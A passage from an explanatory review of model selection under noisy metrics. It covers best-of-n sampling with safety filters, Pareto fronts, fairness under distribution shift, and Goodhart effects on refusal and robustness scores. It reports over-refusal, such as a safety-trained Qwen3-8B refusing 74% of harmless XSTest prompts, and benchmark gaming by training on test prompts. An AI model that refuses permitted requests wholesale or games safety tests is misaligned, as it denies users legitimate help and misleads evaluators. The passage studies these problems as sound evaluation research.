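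The effect was much smaller with real language models. The researchers sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 adversarial prompts, filtered them with Meta's Llama Guard 3, and ranked those that passed with one of two reward models, Beaver or Skywork. They used a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark to label responses as unsafe. The last two columns divide the unsafe results for 256 samples by cause.

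| Reward model | Unsafe, 1 sample | Unsafe, 256 samples | No safe response passed | Unsafe response outscored the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The responses, the filter and the safety labels were the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking. Beaver gave its highest scores to unsafe responses more often than Skywork did. With Google's ShieldGemma as the filter and Beaver as the reward model, the unsafe share rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. These percentages depend on the HarmBench classifier, which also makes mistakes, and the researchers don't treat its labels as ground truth.

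Their remedy, constrained pessimistic sampling, doesn't always return the highest-scoring response. It draws one at random from those that passed, giving higher-scoring responses a greater chance but limiting how far any of them can dominate. If a share κ of passing responses are unsafe, the chance of returning one is at most

$$\kappa + \sqrt{\frac{R}{\beta}\,\kappa(1-\kappa)},$$

where R is the range of reward scores after clipping and β controls how cautious the method is. The limit doesn't depend on the number of samples. In the simulation, with κ = 2.5%, R = 4 and β = 1, it is 34%, and the measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%.

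The method can't remove unsafe responses that the filter let through, and it can do worse than choosing the top-scoring response. With Skywork and 256 samples, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the top-scoring response. Weakening the reward model's influence is a disadvantage when the model already scores safe responses higher.

### From selecting responses to selecting models

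Wachi and colleagues select among outputs from one fixed model rather than among models, but much of their argument still applies if we replace the filter with a fairness or refusal limit and the reward with accuracy or helpfulness. Some unacceptable models wrongly pass the limit, and the final ranking can favour them. Such a model wins either because no acceptable model passed or because it outscored those that did.

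The inequality also applies to random search because, once the validation set is fixed, each randomly drawn configuration is an independent sample that either passes or fails and has a definite score. The tail condition holds in the example where unfair models are 2 points more accurate on average. In that example, a randomly chosen passing model is unfair 80% of the time, but the most accurate passing model is unfair about 98% of the time in a search of 100 configurations and 99% in a search of 1,000.

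The theorem doesn't cover Bayesian optimisation or an AI agent that proposes new configurations after seeing earlier scores. Wachi and colleagues suspect such a search could amplify a filter's errors more, but they haven't tested this.

The errors can also differ in whether a second test exposes them. A learned filter that misjudges a response will misjudge it again, so running it twice doesn't help, but a model that passed because of a lucky sample will probably fail on a different sample of people. In the 1,000-configuration example, an unfair model that passed once has a 22% chance of passing again on a fresh sample of the same size. A flawed automated judge of safety is more like the learned filter, because new test prompts may not expose its errors.

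Uneven errors can mislead model selection even when models don't have to meet a threshold. *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* (2024) studies decision rules that developers train and score on records of another rule's decisions. When the search greatly overestimates how well a few configurations perform, it tends to choose them.

### Pareto fronts on new data

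A developer who doesn't want to set a limit in advance can choose a compromise from the whole Pareto front. But a model that no other beats on validation data may lose to another on test data, as these invented results for three models show.

| Model | Validation accuracy | Validation gap | Test accuracy | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 84% | 9 points | 82% | 8 points |
| Q | 82% | 5 points | 81% | 9 points |
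| R | 79% | 2 points | 79% | 4 points |

On the validation data, each model has a smaller gap but lower accuracy than the one above it, so all three are on the Pareto front. On the test data, P is more accurate than Q and has a smaller gap. A developer who wanted the most accurate model with a validation gap below 6 points would have chosen Q and got a test gap of 9 points.

Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) examine this problem in *Mind the Gap*. Dropping Q and reporting only P and R would make the search look too good, because the developer could have chosen Q before seeing any test results. It would also favor searches that return as many models as possible, since the best are then picked using the test data.

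Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) use a procedure of this type in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*. They search for training weights that make a model both accurate and fair, retrain a model with every set the search tried, and construct the front from test scores. They report better trade-offs than with weights from a fixed formula, most consistently when they optimised for demographic parity. The search offers many sets of weights to choose from and the formula only one, so part of the advantage may come from selection on the test data.

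Feurer and colleagues instead keep the models that were on the validation front and score two subsets of them on the test data. The **optimistic front** contains the models that no other model in the set beats, here P and R. The **pessimistic front** contains the models that don't beat any other, here Q and R. Each front gets a single number, its hypervolume. With two scores, this is the area of results that are no better than some model on the front, measured from a fixed poor result.

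With 70% accuracy and a 20-point gap as the poor result, the validation front has an area of

$$9 \times 18 + 3 \times 15 + 2 \times 11 = 229.$$

The first term covers accuracies from 70% to 79%, where R has the lowest gap, and the other two cover the ranges up to Q and P. On the test data, the optimistic front has an area of 9 × 16 + 3 × 12 = 180 and the pessimistic front has an area of 9 × 16 + 2 × 11 = 166. The difference, 14, is the **approximation gap**. It is zero if all the models are still on the front, even if they all score worse than on the validation data, so a developer should also compare the validation and test areas.

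To test the protocol, the researchers tuned a random forest on 1,000 German credit records and scored it on recall and precision, the share of predicted positives that are correct. The hypervolumes changed with the number of configurations as follows.

| Configurations | Validation | Optimistic test | Pessimistic test | Approximation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 | 0.018 |
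| 100 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.597 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 | 0.066 |

Between 200 and 500 configurations, the validation and optimistic results improved, but the pessimistic result fell almost to its value at 50. The longer search had found better models, but it had also added some to the front that were clearly worse than others on it. The protocol also counts one algorithm as better than another if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic one. By this rule, a linear model was better than the random forest after 50 configurations, the random forest was better after 200, and neither was better after 500. These results come from one split of one small dataset, with 200 test cases, so the exact values are uncertain.

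A larger study, *MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026), found less of a problem. It searched for language-model prompts that were accurate and cheap to run, using 300 examples for the search and 500 for testing. Across four tasks and three models, the approximation gaps were mostly small, with exceptions on news classification and programming. A fairness gap in a small subgroup is probably harder to estimate than running cost, so a Pareto front that includes fairness could be less stable.

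They also used a measure called noisy R2, which models the developer's decision more closely. To compute it, they generated many possible preferences between accuracy and cost, chose the prompt that did best on validation for each preference, and averaged the test results of the chosen prompts. In the example above, each preference that favoured Q would add Q's test scores to the average.

### What theory guarantees about a front

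Súkeník and Lampert (2022) proved in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* that a front from a sample is informative in one direction. Suppose that, for every candidate, the measured value of score i is within C_i of its true value, and that lower is better. For every model h* on the true front, there is then a model ĥ on the measured front with

$$L_i(\hat{h}) \le L_i(h^*) + 2C_i \quad \text{for every score } i,$$

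where L_i is the true value. The proof is short. Either h* is itself on the measured front, or some model on that front measures at least as well on every score. The measurement can flatter that model by at most C_i and count against h* by at most C_i, which gives 2C_i.

The reverse isn't generally true, because a model on the measured front can be far from every model on the true front. Súkeník and Lampert prove this with an example in which the labels are coin flips. Every classifier has a true error of 50%, so the best choice is the simplest one, which always gives the same answer. On a finite sample, more complicated classifiers fit the coin flips better, so they appear on the measured front as trade-offs between simplicity and error, even though their true error is still 50%.

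A guarantee that covers every model on the measured front requires an extra condition called ray completeness. With two scores, this means every straight line from the origin between the two axes meets the true front. The condition fails if no model can reach zero error, and the researchers don't expect it to hold in most practical problems.

Even the first guarantee depends on the size of C_i. For 1,000 finished models and two scores, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives, at 95% confidence, 2C = 4.8 percentage points for an error rate measured on 10,000 people, but 75 points for a subgroup's false negative rate measured on 40 people. The measured front therefore contains a model close to the best in overall accuracy, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing about how that model treats the subgroup.

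## Fairness that does not carry over to a new population

A lender with unlimited validation data from one city would know every candidate model's fairness gap there exactly, so its search would find the fairest model for that city. The same model could still be unfair in the next city, like the mortgage models that Black and colleagues took from Suffolk County and applied elsewhere. Researchers call the difference between the two populations a distribution shift, and a larger sample from the first city would not reduce it.

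### How a zero gap becomes a gap

Consider an invented lender with equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B. In each group, 80% of applicants are salaried and 20% are self-employed, and 60% of both kinds would repay. Of those who would repay, the model approves 90% of the salaried and 60% of the self-employed. It also approves 20% of those who would default. All these rates are the same in both groups, so each has a true positive rate of

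$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.84$$

and an approval rate of 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 58.4%. Both gaps are exactly zero.

The lender then takes the model, unchanged, to a second city, where the applicants differ in one of three ways.

| Type of shift | Change in the second city | True positive rate gap | Approval rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Group B is 20% of applicants instead of 50% | 0 | 0 |
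| Covariate | 60% of group B is self-employed instead of 20% | 12 points | 7.2 points |
| Label | 40% of group B would repay instead of 60% | 0 | 12.8 points |

A **demographic shift** changes the sizes of the groups. It has no effect here because the lender calculates each rate within a group. If B combined several minorities, a change in their proportions could alter B's rates.

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) defines the next two kinds of shift. In a **covariate shift**, the mix of features within a group changes, but people with the same features have the same outcomes as before. Group B's true positive rate falls to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72, although the model treats each kind of applicant as it did in the original population.

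In a **label shift**, the share of people who would repay changes, but the features of those who would repay and those who would default stay the same within each group. True and false positive rates therefore don't change, so equalized odds still holds, but demographic parity fails because group B's approval rate falls to 0.4 × 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 45.6%.

*Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines a **correlation shift** as a change in the correlation between group and outcome. The label shift in the table is also a correlation shift, because the correlation rises from 0 to 0.2 when 60% of A and 40% of B would repay. The paper shows that achieving demographic parity reduces accuracy more when the correlation is strong. A model that gave up accuracy for parity in a population with a strong correlation may therefore be a poor compromise where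 the correlation is weaker.

### Limits on how far fairness can change

If the shift is small and of a known type, a developer can calculate the worst that could happen. Under label shift, a group's approval rate is

$$\text{FPR}_g + Q_g(\text{TPR}_g - \text{FPR}_g),$$

where Q_g is the share of group g that would repay, and TPR_g and FPR_g are its true and false positive rates. Only Q_g changes, so for two groups the approval gap in the new population is at most

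$$\text{old gap} + \sum_g |\text{change in } Q_g| \cdot |\text{TPR}_g - \text{FPR}_g|.$$

For the lender, the bound is 0.2 × (0.84 − 0.20) = 12.8 points, exactly the gap in the table. The bound is too high if both groups' repayment rates move in the same direction, because the changes partly cancel. A lender that can tolerate a 5-point gap is safe as long as the changes in the two repayment rates add up to no more than 7.8 points.

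Chen and colleagues point out that a developer who picks the most accurate of several equally fair models will tend to pick one with a weaker guarantee of fairness under label shift. An accurate model has a large difference between its true and false positive rates, which makes its demographic parity more sensitive to that shift.

Their bound for covariate shift uses a weight ω_g(x), which is how common features x are within group g in the new population, divided by how common they were in the old one. The approval gap is at most

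$$\text{old gap} + \sum_g \sqrt{\beta_g(1-\beta_g)\,\text{Var}(\omega_g)},$$

where β_g is the group's old approval rate. The change in a group's approval rate equals the covariance between approval and the weight, and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. In the example, the weight is 3 for self-employed people in B and 0.5 for salaried ones, which gives a variance of 1. The bound is then 49 points, against an actual gap of 7.2. It is loose because it allows for a model whose approvals depend entirely on the feature that shifted. The two bounds can't simply be added when both kinds of shift occur.

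Another approach is to ask which models would stay fair however large the shift. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Che and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes subpopulation shifts, where familiar kinds of case become more or less common, from domain shifts, where new kinds appear. Suppose a face classifier has no fairness gap on indoor photographs but a 20-point gap on outdoor ones. If 90% of the validation photographs are indoor, the overall gap is about 2 points. If only 10% of the photographs in use are indoor, it is about 18. A search that minimises the overall gap on the validation set could easily select this model.

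They prove that a model with no gap under any condition stays fair when the conditions become more or less common. Their formula gives each condition the same weight in both groups, so the proof does not cover a change in only one group. For example, the lender's model has no gap among salaried or self-employed applicants, but an overall gap appears when self-employment rises only in group B.

Domain shift is harder because the validation data contain no examples of the new cases. An and colleagues trained networks on one collection of face photographs to recognise gender, then tested them on another, measuring the equalized odds gap between racial groups. On the first collection, networks trained with a fairness method called LAFTR had a gap of 2.4 points, compared with 4.8 for ordinary training. On the second, both had a gap of about 10 points, so a developer who chose LAFTR for its smaller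 gap would have lost that advantage. Accuracy also fell, from about 93% to 74%.

### Census data across states and years

Researchers long had little chance to notice changes in fairness between populations because so many of them used the Adult dataset, a single national sample from 1994. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it. They built five new prediction tasks from census surveys, each with separate data for each state and year from 2014 to 2018.

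In one experiment, researchers trained a model in one state to predict who earned more than $50,000, then tested it in the other 49. Accuracy and the gap in positive predictions between racial groups could each rise or fall. A model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in its home state could violate it elsewhere. One fairness method cut the gap by about 10 percentage points in some states and by almost nothing in others, so a developer who compared methods in a single state could easily choose the wrong one for the rest.

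Fairness was much more stable over time. A model trained on national data from 2014 lost a little accuracy by 2018, but its racial gap hardly changed, with or without a fairness method. Ding and colleagues left the reason open. This stability may not hold for smaller populations or other groups. Chen and colleagues used the same surveys to compare men and women within single states, and showed one case where a model from 2014 was both less accurate and less fair by 2018.

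Chen and colleagues also tested which kind of shift had occurred. Differences between states looked mostly like covariate shift, and differences between years looked mostly like label shift, though neither fit was perfect. Their label-shift bound overestimated the real changes over time but was of the right order of magnitude. For moves between states, the covariate-shift bound on demographic parity was useful only for some approval thresholds.

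### Chest X-rays from six datasets

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested model selection under distribution shift. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 hyperparameter settings and three seeds. They then tested the networks on five other datasets, two from Bethesda and one each from Stanford, Alicante in Spain, and Hanoi. The six datasets contain about 850,000 images.

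The tasks were to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs), pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and "no finding" (a healthy X-ray). For the three conditions, the fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the share of cases the model missed. For "no finding", it was the difference in how often the model labeled a sick patient healthy.

The models' relative overall performance carried over well. In every combination of task and patient grouping, the networks that ranked cases best in Boston also tended to do so elsewhere. Absolute performance can still fall at a new hospital. A review of radiology models, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reports that some lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly identified) at outside hospitals.

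Fairness had no such consistent pattern. For effusion, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between a network's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98, so a developer could have confidently chosen a network using the Boston data. For pneumothorax, with patients grouped by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the networks that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5. The other eight had correlations of at least 0.5, so fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere.

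The −0.50 is less reliable than the 0.98. Its p-value implies only about 30 data points, which came from related networks scored on the same images. The Boston test set had 5,027 images of Black women, of which roughly 170 would show a pneumothorax if the condition was as common among them as in the whole dataset. Sampling noise could therefore explain part of the failure. Only the Boston and Stanford datasets record race, so the results for race compare just two places.

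A separate example is harder to attribute to noise. A network trained at Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays had almost no gap between men and women there (−0.1 points). In Boston, the gap was a statistically significant 3.2 points. Yang and colleagues split the change by group:

$$\text{new gap} = \text{old gap} + \text{change for women} - \text{change for men}.$$

After the move to the new population, the share of sick patients whom the network called healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. Apart from rounding, this difference accounts for the new gap, so the Stanford gap did not predict it.

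Networks on the Pareto front for performance and fairness in Boston were often not on it elsewhere. Even in Boston, networks with smaller gaps in error rates on the "no finding" task tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.85.

### Which selection rule worked best elsewhere

Yang and colleagues then compared eight rules for choosing a network using only Boston data. They first excluded networks whose overall performance was more than 5% below that of the best ordinarily trained one. Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and patient grouping, they compared each rule's choice with the network that was fairest on the outside data.

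Two rules led to smaller fairness gaps on average than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Both selected the network whose internal representation of an image revealed least about the patient's group. To measure this, the researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier to predict the group from its representation. DANN, which penalises a network for representations that reveal the group, was the best training method on average.

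The paper reports a p-value below 10⁻⁹³ for one of these comparisons, but a rank test on 42 results per rule could not produce a p-value that small. The reported value seems to come from 1,000 resamples of the same results, so it is little evidence of how reliably the rule would work at another hospital.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that removing group information can't improve an ideal model if the training and test populations are the same. A well-trained model uses group information only if it helps to predict the recorded diagnosis, so removing it makes the model less accurate. Removal can be harmless only if the link between group and diagnosis is missing from the new population, as it might be if the link came from doctors at one hospital labelling two groups differently. A developer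 who follows Yang and colleagues' rule is therefore assuming that the link won't hold in the new population.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that removing group information from a representation can create unfairness. If the representation has the same distribution in every group, so do the model's predictions, a condition called demographic parity. Under demographic parity, if a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of another, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. The alternative is to match representations only among people with the same outcome, which gives equalized odds.

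They tried both on several datasets. The table gives the equalized odds gap, with ROC AUC in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Representations match overall | Representations match within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.28 (0.89) | 0.40 (0.79) | 0.08 (0.86) |
| Dutch | 0.05 (0.90) | 0.31 (0.71) | 0.03 (0.89) |
| Communities & Crime | 0.20 (0.85) | 0.28 (0.67) | 0.28 (0.85) |

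Matching representations overall made all three models less fair and much less accurate. Matching within each outcome greatly reduced the fairness gap on Adult but increased it on Communities & Crime. In theory, a match within each outcome also still holds after a label shift, unlike an overall match.

These results don't refute Yang and colleagues. Parikh and colleagues kept disease or outcome rates the same in training and testing, so they didn't measure what happens at a new hospital. They also removed group information far more thoroughly than most methods do. They suggest that earlier methods helped because they failed to remove this information and only kept networks from fitting their data too closely. Following Yang and colleagues' rule likewise means choosing networks that reveal only somewhat less group information. The rule is a reasonable way to choose between models with similar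 gaps, but a developer shouldn't take it so far that it erases group differences in disease.

### Choosing a model for a new population

The most useful validation data is a sample from the new population that records features, outcomes and group membership, and includes enough people from the smallest subgroup. Developers often have only part of this.

A developer who knows only the make-up of the new population can reweight the old validation data to match it. The lender would learn from local records that 60% of group B is self-employed, give those applicants more weight, and predict the drop to 72% before making any loans in the new city. Reweighting works only if similar people behave the same way in both cities and the old data includes every kind of applicant. It also makes the estimate noisier. If the old data has 40 people in group B who would repay, eight of them self-employed,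 reweighting raises the standard error of the true positive rate from 5.8 to 10.6 percentage points.

Roh and colleagues need only a small sample of outcomes and groups from the new population, without any features. They use it to estimate the new correlation between outcome and group, resample the training data to match, and then apply an ordinary fairness method.

If the developer knows the features and groups of the new cases but not their outcomes, the network can label the cases itself and learn from its most confident labels. On the second collection of faces, this raised LAFTR's accuracy from 74% to 84%, but the gap stayed above 9 points. An and colleagues gave more weight to groups with few confident labels, which reduced the gap to 5.7 points and brought accuracy to 86%. Another combination of existing methods had a similar gap, 5.3 points, but only 75% accuracy.

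Data from the new population can also help to identify the type of shift. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) use statistical independence tests to do this in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. In two medical applications, they found that real shifts could be more complex than researchers usually assume, so a method designed for label shift alone or covariate shift alone may not be enough.

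A developer with no data from the new population can measure the fairness gap separately under each condition likely to change, such as scanner type or employment, and reject models that are fair only on average. A developer with data from several hospitals can leave one hospital out of training and selection, then check whether the chosen model stays fair there. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) describes a worst-case audit that calculates the greatest unfairness among all populations within a chosen distance of the sample. In a test on 10,000 models, this figure usually exceeded the true unfairness, as a cautious estimate should. But the developer has to guess the distance, and a guess large enough to cover a move to another country may produce an upper limit too high to be useful.

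None of these substitutes for testing the model where people will use it. Yang and colleagues recommend regular local checks, and noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require outside validation of medical AI. Outside testing and fairness checks are still uncommon in research. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that 27 had tested a model at an outside centre, 11 had compared its accuracy across groups of mothers, and none had set a fairness threshold in advance.

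## When a refusal or robustness score stops tracking safety

A developer can test refusal on thousands of prompts from the intended users and still choose the wrong model, because the refusal rate is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for safety. It counts declined requests, and a model can decline more of them without becoming safer, for instance by learning the wording of a familiar test. Searching for the model with the highest refusal rate raises that rate whether or not safety improves.

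### Goodhart's law and its four types

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

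In **regressional** Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. If a model refuses 97 of 100 harmful prompts, its score probably reflects both a high true refusal rate and a little luck.

In **extremal** Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Among ordinary models, a higher refusal rate may reflect better judgment, but a model with a rate near 100% may be refusing every request that mentions a knife, including harmless ones.

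In **causal** Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, changing students' grades doesn't teach them anything. Similarly, training a model on a safety test's prompts may not make it safer on other prompts.

In **adversarial** Goodhart, another party with different goals responds to the choice of proxy. The usual example is a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Likewise, a supplier who knows that customers compare products on a public benchmark can tune its product for that benchmark.

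| Type | Selection error | Would more validation data of the same kind cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The winner was lucky, or the test is an imperfect guide to safety | It cures the luck but not the imperfect test |
| Extremal | The search reached models for which the score means something else | No |
| Causal | A training choice raised the score directly | No |
| Adversarial | Suppliers, users or the model itself adapted to the test | No |

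The split answer in the first row follows the distinction between estimation error and misspecification in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025). Estimation error comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows. Misspecification is a mismatch between the formal objective and what the developer meant, and it would remain even with unlimited data.

Regressional Goodhart is also the easiest type to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends using Bayes' rule, which the shrinkage formula for a winner's lead applies. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour appears only when the search goes beyond familiar models.

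The types can be hard to tell apart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a learned reward model that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on its score yields longer answers that are no better. In an experiment, this causal effect would look the same as the regressional one. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) therefore treats the four types as candidate explanations, each of which needs evidence of its own mechanism.

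A developer who knows about such a shortcut can sometimes adjust for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports results on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers on which longer responses tend to score higher. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 56.6 to 54.0.

### When harder selection helps, stalls or harms

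Selecting harder doesn't always make things worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where G is the goal and ξ is the error, which they first assume to be independent of the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

To compare the three cases, suppose the candidates' true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Normal errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, and exponential errors average 0.2. Power-law errors also average 0.2, but the chance that one exceeds x is (0.1/x)² for any x above 0.1, so a few are very large. The table gives the average true quality of candidates with a given measured score.

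| Measured score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that an extreme score almost requires high quality too, so stricter selection keeps helping. When errors are exponentially distributed, increasing an error by a fixed amount makes it rarer by the same factor, however large it already is. Once the score passes 1, a higher score therefore gives no more information about quality, and stricter selection stops helping. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law.

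When errors follow a power law, an error of 5 is only slightly less likely than an error of 4. If a candidate scores 5, nearly all of that score is error, and its expected quality falls back towards 0.5, the average for a candidate picked at random. The developer would have done better to keep a candidate that scored 1.1. This is a strong form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection lowers expected quality.

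For errors with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective a search should be. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal over all candidates, it may be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of them than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2}-1}.$$

With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%. A search that picks one model from 100 keeps the best 1%, which would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

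Few searches could meet that standard, but most sampling noise doesn't require it. A refusal rate averages many yes-or-no results, so its sampling error is close to normal, with thin tails. The dangerous errors are large mismatches between the score and safety in a few unusual candidates, such as a model that refuses everything. The unsafe responses that passed a filter and then had the highest reward were one such mismatch.

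If the error depends on the goal, the error's tail alone doesn't determine whether harder selection improves the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet harder selection drives the goal down without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses another case, in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster. So a developer who has checked the errors of ordinary candidates still can't be sure how a much longer search will turn out.

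### The noise in a refusal rate

Many refusal tests have only about 100 harmful prompts. If a model refuses s of n prompts, the exact 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate p on similar prompts is

$$B(0.025;\, s,\, n-s+1) < p < B(0.975;\, s+1,\, n-s),$$

where B(q; a, b) is the value below which a share q of the beta distribution with parameters a and b lies. If the model refuses every prompt, the upper limit is 100%, and the lower limit is 0.025 to the power 1/n.

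| Refused, out of 100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 39.8% to 60.2% |
| 90 | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 95 | 88.7% to 98.4% |
| 100 | 96.4% to 100% |

A perfect score is thus compatible with a model that answers one harmful request in 28. The difference between 90 and 95 refusals is also weak evidence. Even if the second version refused every prompt the first one did plus five more, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.06. And if a developer compared 20 independent versions that all have a true refusal rate of 90%, the best would score about 95% on average.

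In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues use the same formula to argue that the field's tests are too small. Common test sets have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use only part of one, sometimes as few as 40 prompts, without recording how they chose them. Some key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would have been inconclusive on public datasets alone.

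A robustness score also depends on the details of the test. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack against one Llama model under several reasonable choices of formatting, numerical precision and filtering. The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of the prompts when the model had a system prompt, and on 47% when it didn't. When a developer compares a new model's score with a published one, the difference may come from the test setups rather than the models.

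Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate a separate refusal probability for each prompt. If a model refuses a prompt r times in n runs, and every probability was equally plausible beforehand, the updated distribution is

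$$\text{Beta}(1+r,\; 1+n-r).$$

After five refusals in five runs, there is only a 26% chance that the true probability of refusal exceeds 95%. It would take 58 refusals in a row to raise that chance to 95%.

These extra runs are essential if the developer wants to know about the worst prompt in the set. A new prompt usually adds more information about the average refusal rate than another run of an old one, and the interval above already includes the randomness of a single run. Kher and colleagues saved many runs on other benchmarks by repeating only the prompts whose results were still uncertain. This hardly helped on the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench, because the model they tested, GPT-4o mini, behaved the same way on nearly all of them.

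The last source of error is the judge, usually another language model used to decide whether an answer counts as a refusal. Beyer and colleagues point out that research groups use different judges, often don't check the judges' verdicts by hand, and may overlook errors that depend on the model or the attack.

Such errors can reverse a ranking no matter how many prompts are tested. Suppose model A truly refuses 90% of harmful requests and model B refuses 92%, but B's refusals are more polite. If the judge recognises 98% of A's refusals and 92% of B's, the measured rates are 88.2% and 84.6%, so A ranks higher.

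A good judge model can keep this problem small. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used three judge models to label 19 language models' answers to biology research prompts. The judges gave three different labels in only 2% of cases, and nearly all of those disagreements were about the kind of refusal. A simpler program that looks for typical refusal phrases agreed with the judges on 146 of 150 answers. The four errors were all missed refusals, so the program would slightly understate refusal rates, and more so for models that refuse in unusual words.

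### A model that refuses everything

Even with a perfect judge and unlimited prompts, a model that refused every request would get the highest refusal rate, so a developer also has to measure over-refusal.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety for Whom?* how large the downside can be. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics.

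| Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful political prompts refused | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe answers, average of three general tests | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 2% | 74% |

Of the trained versions, the one with the lowest rate of unsafe answers refuses about three in four of the harmless questions in XSTest. A search on the unsafe-answer rate alone would have picked this version.

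The trade-off depends heavily on the training data. The researchers paired harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic and held out 1,539 pairs for testing. Adding such pairs to the training data cut refusals of the harmless prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless prompts and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones, but a developer who looked only at the harmful prompts would have seen only the second result and rejected the change.

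A model can give very few unsafe answers without refusing many safe prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues cite an earlier method, ThinkSafe, that started from the same model and cut the average rate of unsafe answers to 5.6%, while the trained model refused only 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. ThinkSafe used general harmful requests for training instead of political ones, which may explain part of its advantage on general tests.

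Averaging a model's refusal rate on toxic prompts with its answer rate on harmless ones hides which error the model makes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* gives 26 older models a single score over 150 harmless and 150 toxic prompts. A model would score 0.50 by refusing everything or by answering everything. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B both scored 0.50, and a customer can't tell from that score whether to expect needless refusals or unsafe answers.

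Weidener and colleagues use a difference instead. Their 141 main prompts form 47 sets of three, which ask for the same kind of protein design but vary the target from harmless to borderline to dual-use (useful for both research and harm). They calculate Youden's J,

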